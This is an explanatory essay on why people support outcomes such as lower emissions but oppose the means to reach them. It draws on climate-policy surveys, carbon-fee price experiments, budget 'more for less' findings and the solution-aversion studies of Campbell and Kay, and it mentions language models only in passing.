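# Why people endorse outcomes but oppose the means, and whether language models inherit the pattern

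## What counts as a gap between an outcome and its means

People often favour an outcome but oppose the policies or actions that would bring it about. Majorities want lower emissions but oppose fuel taxes, and many people accept racial equality in principle but reject programmes designed to advance it. Political scientists call the racial case the principle-implementation gap or the principle-policy puzzle. Language models learn to predict text from a large body of mostly human writing, so their answers could show the same pattern.

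Climate policy is a well-measured example. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. In every country, at least three-quarters of respondents considered climate change important and wanted national action against it. They were also asked about a carbon tax, which charges for fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release, with the revenue returned to households as cash. Support was 37% in the high-income countries and 59% in the middle-income countries, though the middle-income samples lean towards educated city-dwellers with internet access.

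Lower emissions are an *outcome*, or end, which is a state of affairs that a researcher asks someone to value. The carbon tax is a *means*, a policy or action that would bring about the outcome or make it more likely. An *ends-means gap* is stated support for an outcome together with opposition to a means of reaching it.

Such a gap belongs to a particular pairing of outcome and means, and a different means can close it. In the same high-income countries, 63% supported a carbon tax whose revenue would pay for environmental infrastructure. In the United States, the national survey in the Program for Public Consultation's *In Battleground States and Districts, People Agree on What To Do* (2026) found 80% in favour of cutting emissions by 2% a year. Tax credits for carbon-free energy drew 77% and stricter fuel-economy rules for new cars 80%, so on those means there was hardly a gap to explain.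 (The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the published results include no carbon tax.)

Not supporting a policy is also different from opposing it. About a third of the respondents Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed neither supported nor opposed the policies on offer, and most of the policies had majority support among those who took a side. If 75 of 100 people want action and 37 support the tax, at least 38 want action without supporting the tax. But if a third of the 100 are neutral on the tax, only about 30 oppose it, and as few as 5 might both want action and oppose the tax. The real number is probably larger, but the percentages who want action and who support the tax aren't enough to show that.

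### Two attitudes, or an attitude and a deed

An ends-means gap is a mismatch between two attitudes, whereas the value-action gap, which psychologists also call the attitude-behaviour gap, is a mismatch between an attitude and behaviour. A driver who supports a fuel tax but drives as much as ever has a value-action gap and no ends-means gap. Someone who wants lower emissions, cycles and gives money to plant trees, but opposes the tax, has only an ends-means gap.

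The first of these people may be sensible. One person driving less has almost no effect on the climate, whereas a tax changes what millions of drivers do. In the 20-country survey, an index of willingness to change one's own habits correlated at 0.6 with an index of support for climate policies, so the two indices do not share almost two-thirds of their variation. Stated willingness is also an attitude, so the link between policy support and actual behavior could be weaker.

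In an experiment within the survey, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents a video about the effects of climate change in their own country. The viewers became more willing to sign a petition and to donate part of a lottery prize they might win, but their views on climate policies hardly changed.

Casting a ballot in a referendum is an action, but voters use it to express an attitude to a policy, and a single ballot almost never decides whether the policy passes. Referendum votes therefore count as evidence about ends-means gaps, though the people who turn out may differ from those who don't.

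### A model of support

How much a person values an outcome settles only part of the question whether they will support a means to it. In a simple model, a person supports means m when

Δp·V > C + S

V is the value the person places on the outcome. Δp is the *perceived effectiveness* of m, or how much the person believes m would raise the chance of the outcome. C is the burden they expect m to impose, including on other people they care about. S is the weight of any objection to the means itself, for instance that it is unfair or intrusive. V, C and S must be in the same unit. For an outcome that comes in degrees, Δp can instead be the share of the hoped-for improvement that the person expects from m.

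Suppose that V = 100 and C = 12, and that the person has no objection to the tax as such, so S = 0. If they think the tax would raise the chance of meeting an emissions target by 10 percentage points, then Δp = 0.1 and the expected benefit is 10, which is less than 12, so they oppose the tax. If they come to believe the increase is 20 points, the expected benefit is 20, and they support it. They valued the outcome equally in both cases, so their initial opposition did not mean that they didn't care about emissions.

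Because V is multiplied by Δp, raising V from 100 to 110 when Δp = 0.1 adds only 1 to the left-hand side, and 11 is still less than 12. Doubling Δp while V stays at 100 adds 10. For someone who thinks the tax would achieve nothing, Δp is zero, so no level of concern about the climate will produce support. This fits what Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found. Support for a policy went with beliefs about its effectiveness, its effect on poorer households and its effect on the respondent's own household, while concern about climate change was not a significant predictor. The researchers point to a simpler possible explanation for that last result, which is that most respondents were already deeply concerned, so concern varied too little between them to predict much.

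The model is a bookkeeping device and does not require people to multiply anything when they answer a survey. It treats the four terms as separate, though they may affect one another. A person who dislikes a tax may for that reason come to doubt that it works or that the problem is serious. Some people also hold objections that no benefit could outweigh, which the model can represent only by making S larger than any possible Δp·V.

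### When a gap is incoherent

Most of the gaps this model describes involve no error of reasoning. A gap is incoherent when a person wants the outcome on balance, accepts that the outcome requires the means and that the means' benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and opposes the means anyway. For example, a person would be incoherent if they opposed the means when V = 100, Δp = 0.2, C = 12, S = 0, and no other acceptable route exists.

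The conditions are strict so that consistent views don't count as gaps. Someone can want lower emissions, other things being equal, and stop wanting them once they see what else would have to be given up. Someone can think a carbon tax is better than nothing and still oppose it because they would prefer a rule limiting what power plants emit. "Worth its cost" has to cover S as well as C, because otherwise everyone with a moral objection to a policy would count as confused.

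The test uses the costs and effects the person believes in, whether or not those beliefs are true. A voter who opposes a tax because they greatly overestimate how much it would add to their household bill is mistaken about the amount, but their position is still coherent.

Few surveys collect enough data to apply the test, which requires all the terms from the same person, on a common scale, along with that person's view of the alternatives. Two percentages from a poll, one for the goal and one for the policy, provide far less than this. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues went further than most by asking each respondent about effectiveness, winners and losers, and their own household, but the answers do not share a unit, so we cannot subtract one from another.

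### How ordinary gaps arise

The table starts from a person who supports a means and changes one number at a time. Each change turns that support into opposition.

| Change | V | Δp | C | S | Δp·V against C + S | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.2 | 12 | 0 | 20 > 12 | Supports |
| Weaker commitment to the outcome | 50 | 0.2 | 12 | 0 | 10 < 12 | Opposes |
| More doubt about the means | 100 | 0.1 | 12 | 0 | 10 < 12 | Opposes |
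| Higher expected cost | 100 | 0.2 | 25 | 0 | 20 < 25 | Opposes |
| Objection to the means itself | 100 | 0.2 | 12 | 10 | 20 < 22 | Opposes |

Weak commitment to a goal is easy to miss when a survey lets respondents call as many goals as they like a high priority. In the Program for Public Consultation's national survey, 81% called reducing greenhouse gas emissions a high priority for the government, but 86% said the same of air pollution. When voters had to compare goals, 71% considered fighting disease and hunger more important than reducing carbon emissions, and 20% put emissions first (Napolitan News, 2026). The trade-off between goals also appears in judgments of a particular law. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) found that people who gave more weight to economic growth or freedom as policy goals considered an environmental law less sensible, while people who gave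 more weight to the environment considered it more sensible. This is a correlation, and liking the law could have shaped the goals people stated.

Perceived effectiveness is the difference between the chance of the outcome with the means and the chance without it, so it can be small for opposite reasons. A person may think the means will fail, as many who doubt carbon taxes do, or that the outcome will happen anyway. Swissinfo's *Climate is a concern in Switzerland but no longer a priority* reports that Lukas Golder, a political scientist at the polling institute gfs.bern, gave the second reason for a lost Swiss climate vote, saying that many people believe existing policy is already sufficient.

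Testing whether the right-hand side of the inequality matters by itself requires holding the left-hand side constant. Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*. In spring 2023 they described to a representative sample of Americans four ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from power plants by 20%: a tax on consumers' electricity, a tax on the plants, a market in pollution permits, and a standard capping each plant's rate of emissions. Only 14% supported the consumer tax and 27% the tax on plants. The standard had the most support, at less than 40%. Since the cut was the same each time, the differences cannot come from V. They cannot come from Δp either, if respondents believed the descriptions. In a follow-up survey the researchers told people to assume proper enforcement without loopholes,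 and the rankings hardly changed, which suggests that unstated doubts about enforcement did not explain the rankings.

That leaves C and S, and the respondents' reasons mostly support C. Almost 70% cited electricity bills as a consideration in their ranking, and they expected the consumer tax to raise bills by far the most. Standard economic theory gives little reason to expect this, because a tax on producers also raises prices. But 55% also cited fairness, so some of the resistance may be an objection to the means itself. The means also affected how large an emissions cut people wanted. On average, they preferred a cut of 13% under a standard but only 1% to 2% under a consumer tax.

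Support rises when someone else pays. In a YouGov poll of six EU countries, 59% said that heavy industry should pay for its carbon dioxide emissions and 23% disagreed, according to the EEB's *Seven in ten across Europe say biggest polluters and climate laggards should pay more* (2026). Support was lower in Germany (47%) and Poland (40%). The EEB is an environmental federation, and a campaign group commissioned the poll.

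Objections to the means itself are harder to isolate. In several EU countries, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared support for a ban on combustion-engine cars with support for a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one. The ban was consistently more popular, although the penalty leaves buyers an option that the ban removes. The researchers suggest that people think it unfair that the rich could pay the penalty and still buy the car. That would be a case of S, but a ban might also seem more certain to work, in which case part of the difference belongs to Δp.

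### Gaps from the question and from the count

Sometimes the wording of a question produces the gap, even though all four terms stay the same. In January 2026, US voters said by 52% to 37% that keeping cars affordable for American families mattered more than reducing emissions. In an earlier, differently worded question about vehicle costs, they had put climate change first. Napolitan News concluded that voters rank climate change above cheaper vehicles for their own sake, but below affordability. That may be right, but it may also be that mentioning families made the cost more vivid. In that case, a pollster could take the goal from one question and the policy from the other and report a conflict that no respondent had felt.

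Switzerland illustrates a different problem with counting, because its citizens vote on goals and means separately. In June 2023, 59.1% of voters approved the Climate and Innovation Act on a turnout of 42.5%, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular vote on 18.06.2023*. This made net zero emissions by 2050 "a goal approved by the electorate", in the words of the Swiss government's *Initiative for a Future*. In November 2025, more than 78% rejected a tax on gifts and inheritances above 50 million francs that would have paid for climate policy, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026, 70.7% voted against a climate fund worth 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year, on a turnout of 55.5%, according to AFP's *Swiss vote down proposal for massive 'climate fund'* (2026).

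Cost probably explains some of this. Cloé Jans, also of gfs.bern, told Swissinfo that many people feared they would pay for the fund themselves, perhaps through a higher sales tax. Her explanation fits the inheritance tax less well, since few voters will ever leave or receive 50 million francs. Voters seem more likely to have objected to the tax itself or worried about its effect on the economy.

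The two results could also have come from different voters. The 2023 yes votes came from about 25% of the electorate (59.1% of the 42.5% who voted) and the 2026 no votes from about 39% (70.7% of 55.5%). Those shares add up to 64%, so it is possible that nobody voted for the goal and against the fund. Some people surely did, but we can't tell how many from the totals. Who turned out clearly mattered in 2023. A similar law had failed in 2021, and Swissinfo's *Swiss acceptance of climate law due to low right-wing mobilisation* reports that gfs.bern attributed the later success partly to low turnout on the right.

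Even if the same people voted every time, the totals could still be misleading. Suppose 100 voters all want lower emissions, but 34 will accept only a carbon tax, 33 only a standard and 33 only subsidies. Each proposal, put to a vote alone, loses by about two to one. The electorate appears to want the outcome and oppose every means to it, even though each voter accepts one.

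## Support that falls when the cost is stated

Questions about a goal usually leave out the burden of achieving it, while questions about a policy usually imply it. A pollster who asks whether the country should cut emissions is asking about V, the value of the outcome. Asking about a fuel tax also brings in C, the burden, because people know that somebody has to pay a tax. Support could fall between the two questions simply because only the second made people think about the burden.

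People who aren't told what a policy costs may supply their own estimate, which can be much too high. Stone, in *'Wildly overestimated'*, reported polling in which the British public expected net zero to cost 140 times more than the forecast of the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser. Hearing the official figure should make someone with that estimate more supportive. A stated cost should lower support only among people who had assumed a smaller one or had not been thinking about cost.

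Many people in Britain seem to think about net zero without thinking about their bills. Persuasion UK's *Opposition and apathy* reports that most voters blame rising energy bills on profiteering by energy companies and foreign gas, and that only the Reform party's core supporters consistently blame net zero. But support for particular climate policies weakens when people associate them with cost, hassle or unfairness.

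### A price most people accept

Some surveys state a price and still find large majorities. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* covers a survey by Andre and colleagues (2024), who added four questions to the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022 and reached nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In the survey, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6% would give a smaller share. When the question stated no price, support was 20 points higher, with 89% wanting their government to do more.

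People in richer countries were less willing to give. In the richest fifth of countries, an average of 62% of people would give 1%, compared with 78% in the poorest fifth. The researchers suggest that people in rich countries, whose economies emit more, may expect to have to change their lives more drastically.

These respondents didn't have to give any money, but their answers probably reflect some willingness to do so. In a separate US sample, those who said they would give 1% also donated 43% more to a climate charity. A bigger limitation is that the question didn't specify who would collect the money or how they would spend it, so respondents could imagine whatever use they liked best. A real policy has to specify these details, so it loses some people who would have paid for something else.

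### What a dollar a month does

The best way to measure how a price affects support is to describe the same policy to everyone and vary only its cost. AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, did this with 3,154 US adults in September 2025. It asked them to suppose that Congress was going to impose a carbon fee to combat climate change, and told each person that the law would raise their household's monthly energy costs by one of six randomly chosen amounts.

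| Added monthly cost | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| $10 | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| $20 | 29% | 28% | 42% |
| $40 | 24% | 27% | 48% |
| $75 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| $100 | 22% | 31% | 47% |

Respondents were randomly assigned a price, so the six groups should have cared about the climate equally on average, and the fall from 38% to 22% is a real effect of the amount. Each group had only about 500 people, so the apparent recovery at $100 is probably noise. AP-NORC also ran the same experiment in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and in all four years support was between 16 and 21 points lower at $100 than at $1.

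In the model's terms, AP-NORC set C itself, so the share of supporters at each price is roughly the share of people whose Δp·V − S exceeds that price.

Surprisingly, slightly more people opposed the law than supported it even at $1 a month (top row), though hardly any household would notice $12 a year. Most of the opposition at $100 was already present at $1, so the size of the fee can't explain it. People who opposed the law at $1 may doubt that the fee would do anything, object to it on principle, or suspect that it would soon rise. No group heard a version without a cost, so we can't tell from this experiment how many would have opposed a free law.

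Support depends heavily on who appears to be paying. In the same survey, 56% supported a tax on companies' carbon emissions, and only 17% opposed it. Support for the household fee, even at $1, was 18 points lower, a gap about as large as the effect of raising the household's bill from $1 to $100. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in more than the payer. But the gap is hard to explain if people are simply weighing costs, since companies would pass on some of the tax in their prices, as they would the tax on power plants in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026), from the University of Chicago institute that funds the poll, found the same split a year later, with 62% saying companies should pay a carbon tax while most people were unwilling to pay a monthly fee.

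Most people in these polls do not support a fee of even $1, so the average amount that respondents are willing to pay is not a fee that most of the public would accept. AP-NORC reported that Americans were willing to pay about $30 a month on average in 2025, and EPIC put the average at about $29 in 2026, the lowest in a decade after inflation.

This is because a minority would pay a lot. If everyone who supports the law at a given price would also support it at any lower price, the table implies that respondents would pay an average of about $23 a month, ignoring any amount above $100. Around $20 of this comes from the fifth of respondents who would accept $100. A Napolitan News Service (2026) survey of registered voters found a similar spread, with 38% unwilling to pay anything and 8% answering "Whatever it takes".

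The response options also affect the level of support. In an early round of the same poll, 71% wanted the federal government to act on global warming, 57% would accept a cost of $1 a month and 39% would accept $10, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The other 61% rejected the $10 cost, so nobody was counted as neutral, whereas 28% chose the neutral option at $10 in 2025. Some of the apparent decline in support since that early poll could therefore come from people who previously had to choose between accepting and rejecting the cost.

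### Net zero, with and without the bill

Since 2019, Deltapoll has asked people in Britain whether they approve of the law requiring net zero emissions by 2050. The question mentions heavy cuts in fossil fuels but not what anyone would pay. Approval fell from 60% in 2019 to 46% in August 2026, according to *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support* (Fisher, 2026). Disapproval rose less, from 8% to 19%, and 36% now have no view or are neutral. Because support for the net zero goal has changed this much, a fair comparison with support for a policy needs both answers from around the same date.

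King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) reports support with and without a stated cost from a single survey of 4,027 people in August 2025. 64% wanted the UK to reach net zero by 2050 or sooner, but only 44% said they would be more likely to vote for a party that would act strongly on the climate even if that meant more expensive energy and more investment. Another 32% preferred a party that would slow climate action down. The 20-point drop matches the one in the survey by Andre and colleagues, though here the question also changed from a target to a party, and people choose parties for many reasons.

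Support for the individual policies in that survey varied widely. Subsidies for electric cars, "even if it might mean higher fuel duty", had 34% in favour and 41% against. Heat-pump grants had 45% in favour and 24% against. The most popular policy was a tax that rises the more often someone flies, with 52% in favour and 25% against. It is openly a tax, but most people probably don't expect to pay much of it.

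As noted in the previous section, two separate percentages can't show how many people hold both views. YouGov's *How far does the public support net zero* (November 2025) avoids this problem by reporting what supporters of the goal think of each policy. It found that 60% of the public supported net zero. Among those supporters, 57% favoured making air travellers pay more tax the further they fly, but only 15% favoured a new tax on gas bills to encourage people to switch to electricity. So about half of the public (85% of 60%) supports net zero without supporting the gas tax. Supporters also said by 56% to 33% that keeping household bills down mattered more than reducing emissions.

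However, 41% of the people who thought net zero would leave them worse off still supported it, while 50% opposed it. Among those who expected to benefit, 94% supported it. Expected losses may not explain this whole gap, because people who dislike net zero for other reasons may be more likely to believe that it will cost them money.

Support can also fall when the stated drawback is visual rather than financial. Ipsos (2025) found that 66% of British adults supported more clean energy generation in their local area. Support rose to 78% if the new generation cut their energy bills, and fell to 48% when they were asked whether they would support it "even if" it changed the look of the local landscape. The same people gave all these answers in one sitting, so they could see which condition was changing and may have adjusted their answers to match.

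Support can also fall when a message mentions cost without saying how much people would pay. Climate Outreach's *The cost and fairness of tackling climate change* (2025) reports that messages calling a climate policy "costly" or "expensive" reduced support for it. In the same research, more people supported than opposed the government's plan for clean electricity by 2030, even with a short-term rise in bills. That question paired the cost with a date and a visible result, which may have made the cost seem worth paying.

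### More services and lower taxes

A government can also hide the price of a climate policy by paying for it out of general taxation. Stötzer and Zimmermann (2026), in *Morality and Climate Policy Attitudes*, surveyed 1,337 Americans in February 2023 and found that 86.2% wanted the United States to take measures against climate change. A green infrastructure programme had 77.5% support, but a carbon tax that returned money to people as cash transfers had only 54.9%. People have to pay for the infrastructure too, but the programme's name doesn't make this obvious.

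Krosnick and MacInnis (2024), in *Partisan Views*, found the same pattern across 22 climate policies. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured tax breaks for companies that produce renewable electricity, public money for planting trees, and paying to retrain fossil fuel workers. The only two policies that majorities of both parties opposed were higher taxes on gasoline and on electricity. The electricity tax increase was favoured by 27% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans.

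Political scientists had noticed this pattern in public budgets long before. In June 1978 Californians voted for Proposition 13, which sharply cut their property taxes. In *Do People Want Something for Nothing*, Jack Citrin (1979) examined polling around the vote and found that people wanted lower taxes but wanted spending on most public services to stay the same or rise, with welfare the main exception. Susan Welch (1985) called this *The "More for Less" Paradox*, and the name came into common use.

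In a closely related puzzle, many Americans surveyed in 1964 were conservative on general principles but liberal on particular federal programmes. Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril reported this in *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967). On questions of principle, such as whether the government interferes too much, 50% of Americans came out as conservative and 16% as liberal. On questions about programmes, such as aid to schools and medical care for the elderly, 65% came out as liberal and 14% as conservative. Researchers now call the general outlook *symbolic ideology* and the views on programmes *operational ideology*.

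Christopher Ellis and James Stimson (2012), in *Ideology in America*, showed that the mismatch had lasted for decades, and called the people who hold both views "conflicted conservatives". They argue that many Americans use "conservative" to describe a religious or traditional way of life, and carry the word over into politics without drawing conclusions about the budget. If that is right, these people are not contradicting themselves, and researchers have read a fiscal position into a label that they use to mean something else.

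Recent polls still show both halves of the pattern. In Gallup's polling for 2024, 37% of Americans called themselves conservative and 25% liberal. In January 2025, the centre that ran the carbon-fee experiment found that about two-thirds of Americans thought the country spent too little on Social Security, the public pension, and a similar share said the same about education. In its 2023 poll, 60% said the federal government spent too much overall.

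### When respondents have to balance the books

People can ignore the budget constraint when they are asked about one programme at a time. If spending rises and taxes fall, the government must borrow more unless it finds other revenue. John Mark Hansen (1998), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance*, used survey questions that included this constraint, such as whether people would accept higher taxes to spend more on domestic programmes, or cuts in those programmes to lower taxes. The answers were mostly consistent with one another, and people tended to prefer the existing budget to the changes on offer, which one would not expect if they simply wanted more spending and lower taxes at once.

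Later experiments in Europe separated the effect of stating the cost from the effect of the programme itself. Marius Busemeyer and Julian Garritzmann (2017), in *Public opinion on policy and budgetary trade-offs in European welfare states*, asked people in eight countries about spending more on education. Large majorities were in favour when asked only about the extra spending, but support dropped considerably when the money had to come from higher taxes, more debt or cuts to other programmes.

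Björn Bremer and Reto Bürgisser (2023) found the same pattern for lower government debt in *Do citizens care about government debt?*, which reports survey experiments in Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK. People liked the idea of reducing debt when it was presented without trade-offs, but were much less keen when it required spending cuts or higher taxes. The effect, also seen with schools and the climate, therefore isn't peculiar to people who want a bigger state.

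In *How the American Public Would Deal with the Budget Deficit* (2011), the Program for Public Consultation showed people the main items of the federal budget and the projected deficit, then let them change spending and taxes. The average respondent cut spending by about $146 billion and raised revenue by about $291 billion, which closed around 70% of the deficit. Majorities were willing to raise income taxes on people earning over $100,000.

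When people have to choose, they mostly stop asking for the impossible combination of more spending, lower taxes and less debt. The ordinary gap between liking a programme and being willing to pay for it remains, as the model predicts. But an exercise on a screen is easier than a real budget, because no one in it loses a job or gets a larger tax bill.

### Is it something for nothing?

People can want both better services and lower taxes without making a mistake in arithmetic, for at least three reasons. They may think the government wastes so much that it could do more with less. They may want someone else to pay. Or they may want to move money from programmes they dislike to ones they like. But they could also have the arithmetic wrong.

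Belief that the government wastes money was widespread in the polls Citrin studied, and it makes it coherent to want lower taxes without losing services. But savings big enough to pay for a large tax cut would have to come at least partly from programmes that most voters want to protect, because Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, defence and interest on the debt account for more than two-thirds of US federal spending.

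Plans to pay for one programme by cutting another can also rest on mistaken beliefs about the budget. Foreign aid is the programme Americans most often want to cut, and in a 2015 Kaiser Family Foundation survey their average guess was that it took up 26% of the federal budget. The true figure was under 1%. Halving foreign aid to pay for better schools would be a consistent plan if aid were a quarter of the budget, but it would actually free up little money. By the test in the previous section, a voter who proposes this because they overestimate the aid budget is misinformed rather than incoherent.

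The popularity of the corporate carbon tax, and of taxes on high earners in the budget exercise, is good evidence that people want others to pay. *Why citizens support (or resist) climate policy* (Clerici, Trantidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 Italians in a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge made-up policies whose features vary at random. People preferred climate policies that taxed emissions or the wealthy, and liked policies less when the cost fell more heavily on the poor.

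Selfishness may not explain all of this. Most people are not wealthy, so taxing the wealthy serves their interests, but they may also think it fair, and the Italian result fits either motive. When Climate Outreach asked people in Britain to pick priorities for climate policy from a list, more chose making it affordable for the least well off than making it affordable "for me", though some may have picked the answer that sounded better. Even so, a campaign that promised only to protect people's own bills would leave out something many say they care about more.

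## Solution aversion: doubting the problem because of the remedy

People who object to the cost of a climate policy can still say they want lower emissions. But some may resolve the conflict by deciding that emissions aren't much of a problem. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that disliking a remedy can cause this kind of doubt, which they call motivated disbelief.

Their explanation has three steps. First, people usually hear about a problem and a remedy together, such as climate change and government regulation. The remedy threatens something they value, such as a free market. They then come to doubt the problem, because without a problem there is nothing to regulate. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem", Campbell said in *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, a Duke Today press release from the university where both men worked.

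Psychologists already knew that people tend to reason towards conclusions they would like to be true, a tendency called motivated reasoning. Some had attributed conservatives' doubts about climate change to their reaction to the threat itself. Campbell and Kay instead attributed these doubts to dislike of the proposed remedy. If they are right, belief in the problem should change when the remedy changes, even if the evidence stays the same.

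The NESS's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014), a post on a blog about science and scepticism, includes an email from a reader who says most climate sceptics accept that the earth is warming. According to the reader, they deny that the warming is an imminent threat that governments must counter, because they think any action would be ineffective or harmful. On this account, sceptics treat an objection to the remedy as a reason to reject the threat.

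Solution aversion links terms that are separate in the first section's inequality. The value V that someone places on cutting emissions depends on how likely they think emissions are to do harm. So we can write V = q·D, where q is that probability and D is the value of cutting emissions if they do harm.

Suppose someone has q = 0.8 and D = 125, so V = 100. They think a carbon tax would achieve a fifth of the hoped-for improvement (Δp = 0.2), expect a burden of C = 12, and have an objection to the tax itself of S = 10. The benefit is 20 and the drawbacks are 22, so they oppose the tax while still wanting lower emissions. This position is coherent but uncomfortable, because it leaves unsolved a problem they consider serious. If their dislike of the tax lowers q to 0.4, V falls to 50 and the benefit to 10. They still oppose the tax, but have less reason to regret leaving the problem unsolved.

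The gap between ends and means closes when a person who still opposes the means gives up the belief that made the end worth wanting. A survey that looks for people who want lower emissions but oppose a tax to reduce them could miss this person, so polls may understate how much opposition to a policy interferes with its goal.

The doubt a remedy causes can also persist when someone proposes a different one. Suppose the new policy is as effective and costly as the tax, but the person has no objection to it (S = 0). At q = 0.8 they would support it, since 20 is more than 12. At q = 0.4 they would oppose it, since 10 is less than 12, unless the new remedy also restores their belief in the problem.

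### Four studies of climate, pollution and crime

Campbell and Kay began with a correlational study. In the figures that The NESS quotes from the paper, 60% of Republicans agreed with the climate science, compared with 81% of Democrats. Republicans also thought it less likely that humans were causing climate change, by more than a standard deviation. They scored higher on belief in free markets (82 against 59) and expected climate solutions to do more harm to the economy.

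People who expected climate policy to do more economic harm were also more sceptical about climate change. This fits solution aversion, but the scepticism could instead have caused the expectation of harm, because someone who already thinks the problem is imaginary will see any money spent on it as wasted.

Campbell and Kay tested experimentally whether the proposed remedy affects belief in the problem. Republicans and Democrats read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, expected temperatures to rise by 3.2°F (1.8°C) this century and held humans responsible. Some participants also read a proposal for restrictive regulation of emissions, while others read a proposal for the United States to profit by leading the world in green technology.

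Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the forecast when the remedy was regulation, and 55% when it was green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' agreement. This doesn't show that Democrats are immune to solution aversion, because they had little reason to dislike either remedy. Campbell told VICE News that the market remedy still addressed something Democrats cared about and wasn't extreme enough for them to oppose.

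The next experiment, on air pollution, included only Republicans. They read strong claims from the American Lung Association about the danger to health, paired with either a market-based or a government remedy. Those who believed more strongly in free markets were especially likely to accept the claims when the remedy was market-based. Party membership alone can't explain this result, since everyone was a Republican, though strong believers in free markets may also be stronger partisans.

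Campbell and Kay then looked for the same pattern on the left. The problem was violent home break-ins, and the remedy was either tighter or looser gun laws. Supporters of gun control rated the problem as significantly more severe when the remedy was tighter laws. Supporters of gun rights tended to rate it as more severe when the remedy was looser laws, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is the best evidence in the paper that solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives, although it comes from one experiment about gun laws.

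### What the percentages measure

Press accounts give two different pairs of numbers for the climate experiment. Duke Today reported 22% and 55%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in a 2014 Bangor Daily News column, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, that 17% of Republicans agreed with the IPCC when the remedy was regulation and 64% when it was green technology.

The NESS quotes a sentence from the paper that gives 22% and 55% as the rates of agreement with the climate science. Duke Today describes agreement as believing that temperatures would rise by at least the amount in the statement. Sunstein also describes his figures as agreement with the IPCC, but they don't match the paper's sentence, so 22% and 55% are safer to use.

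A Republican who expected a rise of 2.5°F would be among the 78% who disagreed, despite expecting considerable warming. Someone whose estimate fell from 3.3°F to 3.1°F would switch from agreeing to disagreeing. So the result doesn't mean that regulation led a third of Republicans to deny climate change.

It's also unclear which remedy had the effect, because the experiment compared the two only with each other, not with a group that read about neither. Regulation may have lowered belief, or green technology may have raised it. In the correlational study, 60% of Republicans agreed, which is closer to the 55% in the green technology group than to the 22% in the regulation group. This suggests that regulation lowered belief more than green technology raised it. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies may not have measured agreement in the same way.

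The three experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each, according to Duke Today. If 188 people took part in the climate experiment and half were Republicans, about 47 Republicans read about each remedy, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33-point difference runs from about 14 to 52 points. Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects when researchers publish mainly the significant results. Campbell and Kay called for larger samples.

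### Could the doubt be reasonable?

Sunstein compares solution aversion to a patient's reaction to a diagnosis. A patient who faces a year of gruelling treatment may insist on a second opinion, while one who needs only a pill may just take it. It's reasonable for the first patient to check more carefully, because a mistaken diagnosis would put them through a year of needless suffering. But the harshness of the treatment is no reason to think the diagnosis is less likely to be right, and the Republicans in the climate experiment did lower their estimates.

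Republicans expected less warming when the proposed remedy was restrictive regulation. They may have had a reason, because a remedy can carry information about the problem. But drastic remedies usually suggest serious problems, so reasoning this way should have made them expect more warming.

People might also infer something about the speaker from the remedy, which is a stronger rival explanation. Suppose a reader initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. An impartial expert would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the expert should raise the reader's belief to 90%. A campaigner who wants regulation anyway might make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the campaigner should raise the reader's belief to only 60%. A reader who takes a call for regulation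 as a sign that the speaker is a campaigner will therefore doubt the claim more, without any wishful thinking.

Distrust of the speaker is a less plausible explanation for the climate experiment, because the forecast came from the IPCC whichever remedy people read about. Still, Republicans who saw the call for regulation may have concluded that the text came from political opponents and trusted its account of the science less. An experiment could separate distrust of the speaker from dislike of the remedy by having a known opponent of regulation reluctantly propose it. The doubt should mostly disappear if it comes from distrust of the speaker, and remain if it comes from dislike of the remedy.

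One climate remedy restricted people and the other offered them a profit, so the experiment changed the expected burden (C) as well as any objection to regulation itself (S). Republicans may have been reacting to the expected burden. Some may also have answered the question about temperatures to express opposition to the policy, without changing what they believed.

### Tests with larger samples

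The 33-point difference that Campbell and Kay found would make the choice of remedy far more powerful than most of the messages researchers have tried. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with 76,033 participants and found that an intervention shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average. By a common conversion, Campbell and Kay's difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, or ten times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since they compared a welcome remedy with an unwelcome one, while the other experiments compared a message with a control condition.

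Rode and colleagues found no significant difference between types of intervention, or between people of different political affiliations. They had too few experiments on economic messages to separate those about free-market solutions from those about economic harm, so the average could hide an unusually strong effect of free-market solutions.

They also found that interventions changed support for policy less than they changed belief in climate change. So a more welcome remedy may restore someone's belief in the problem (q), but it would leave their objections to a carbon tax (S) in place.

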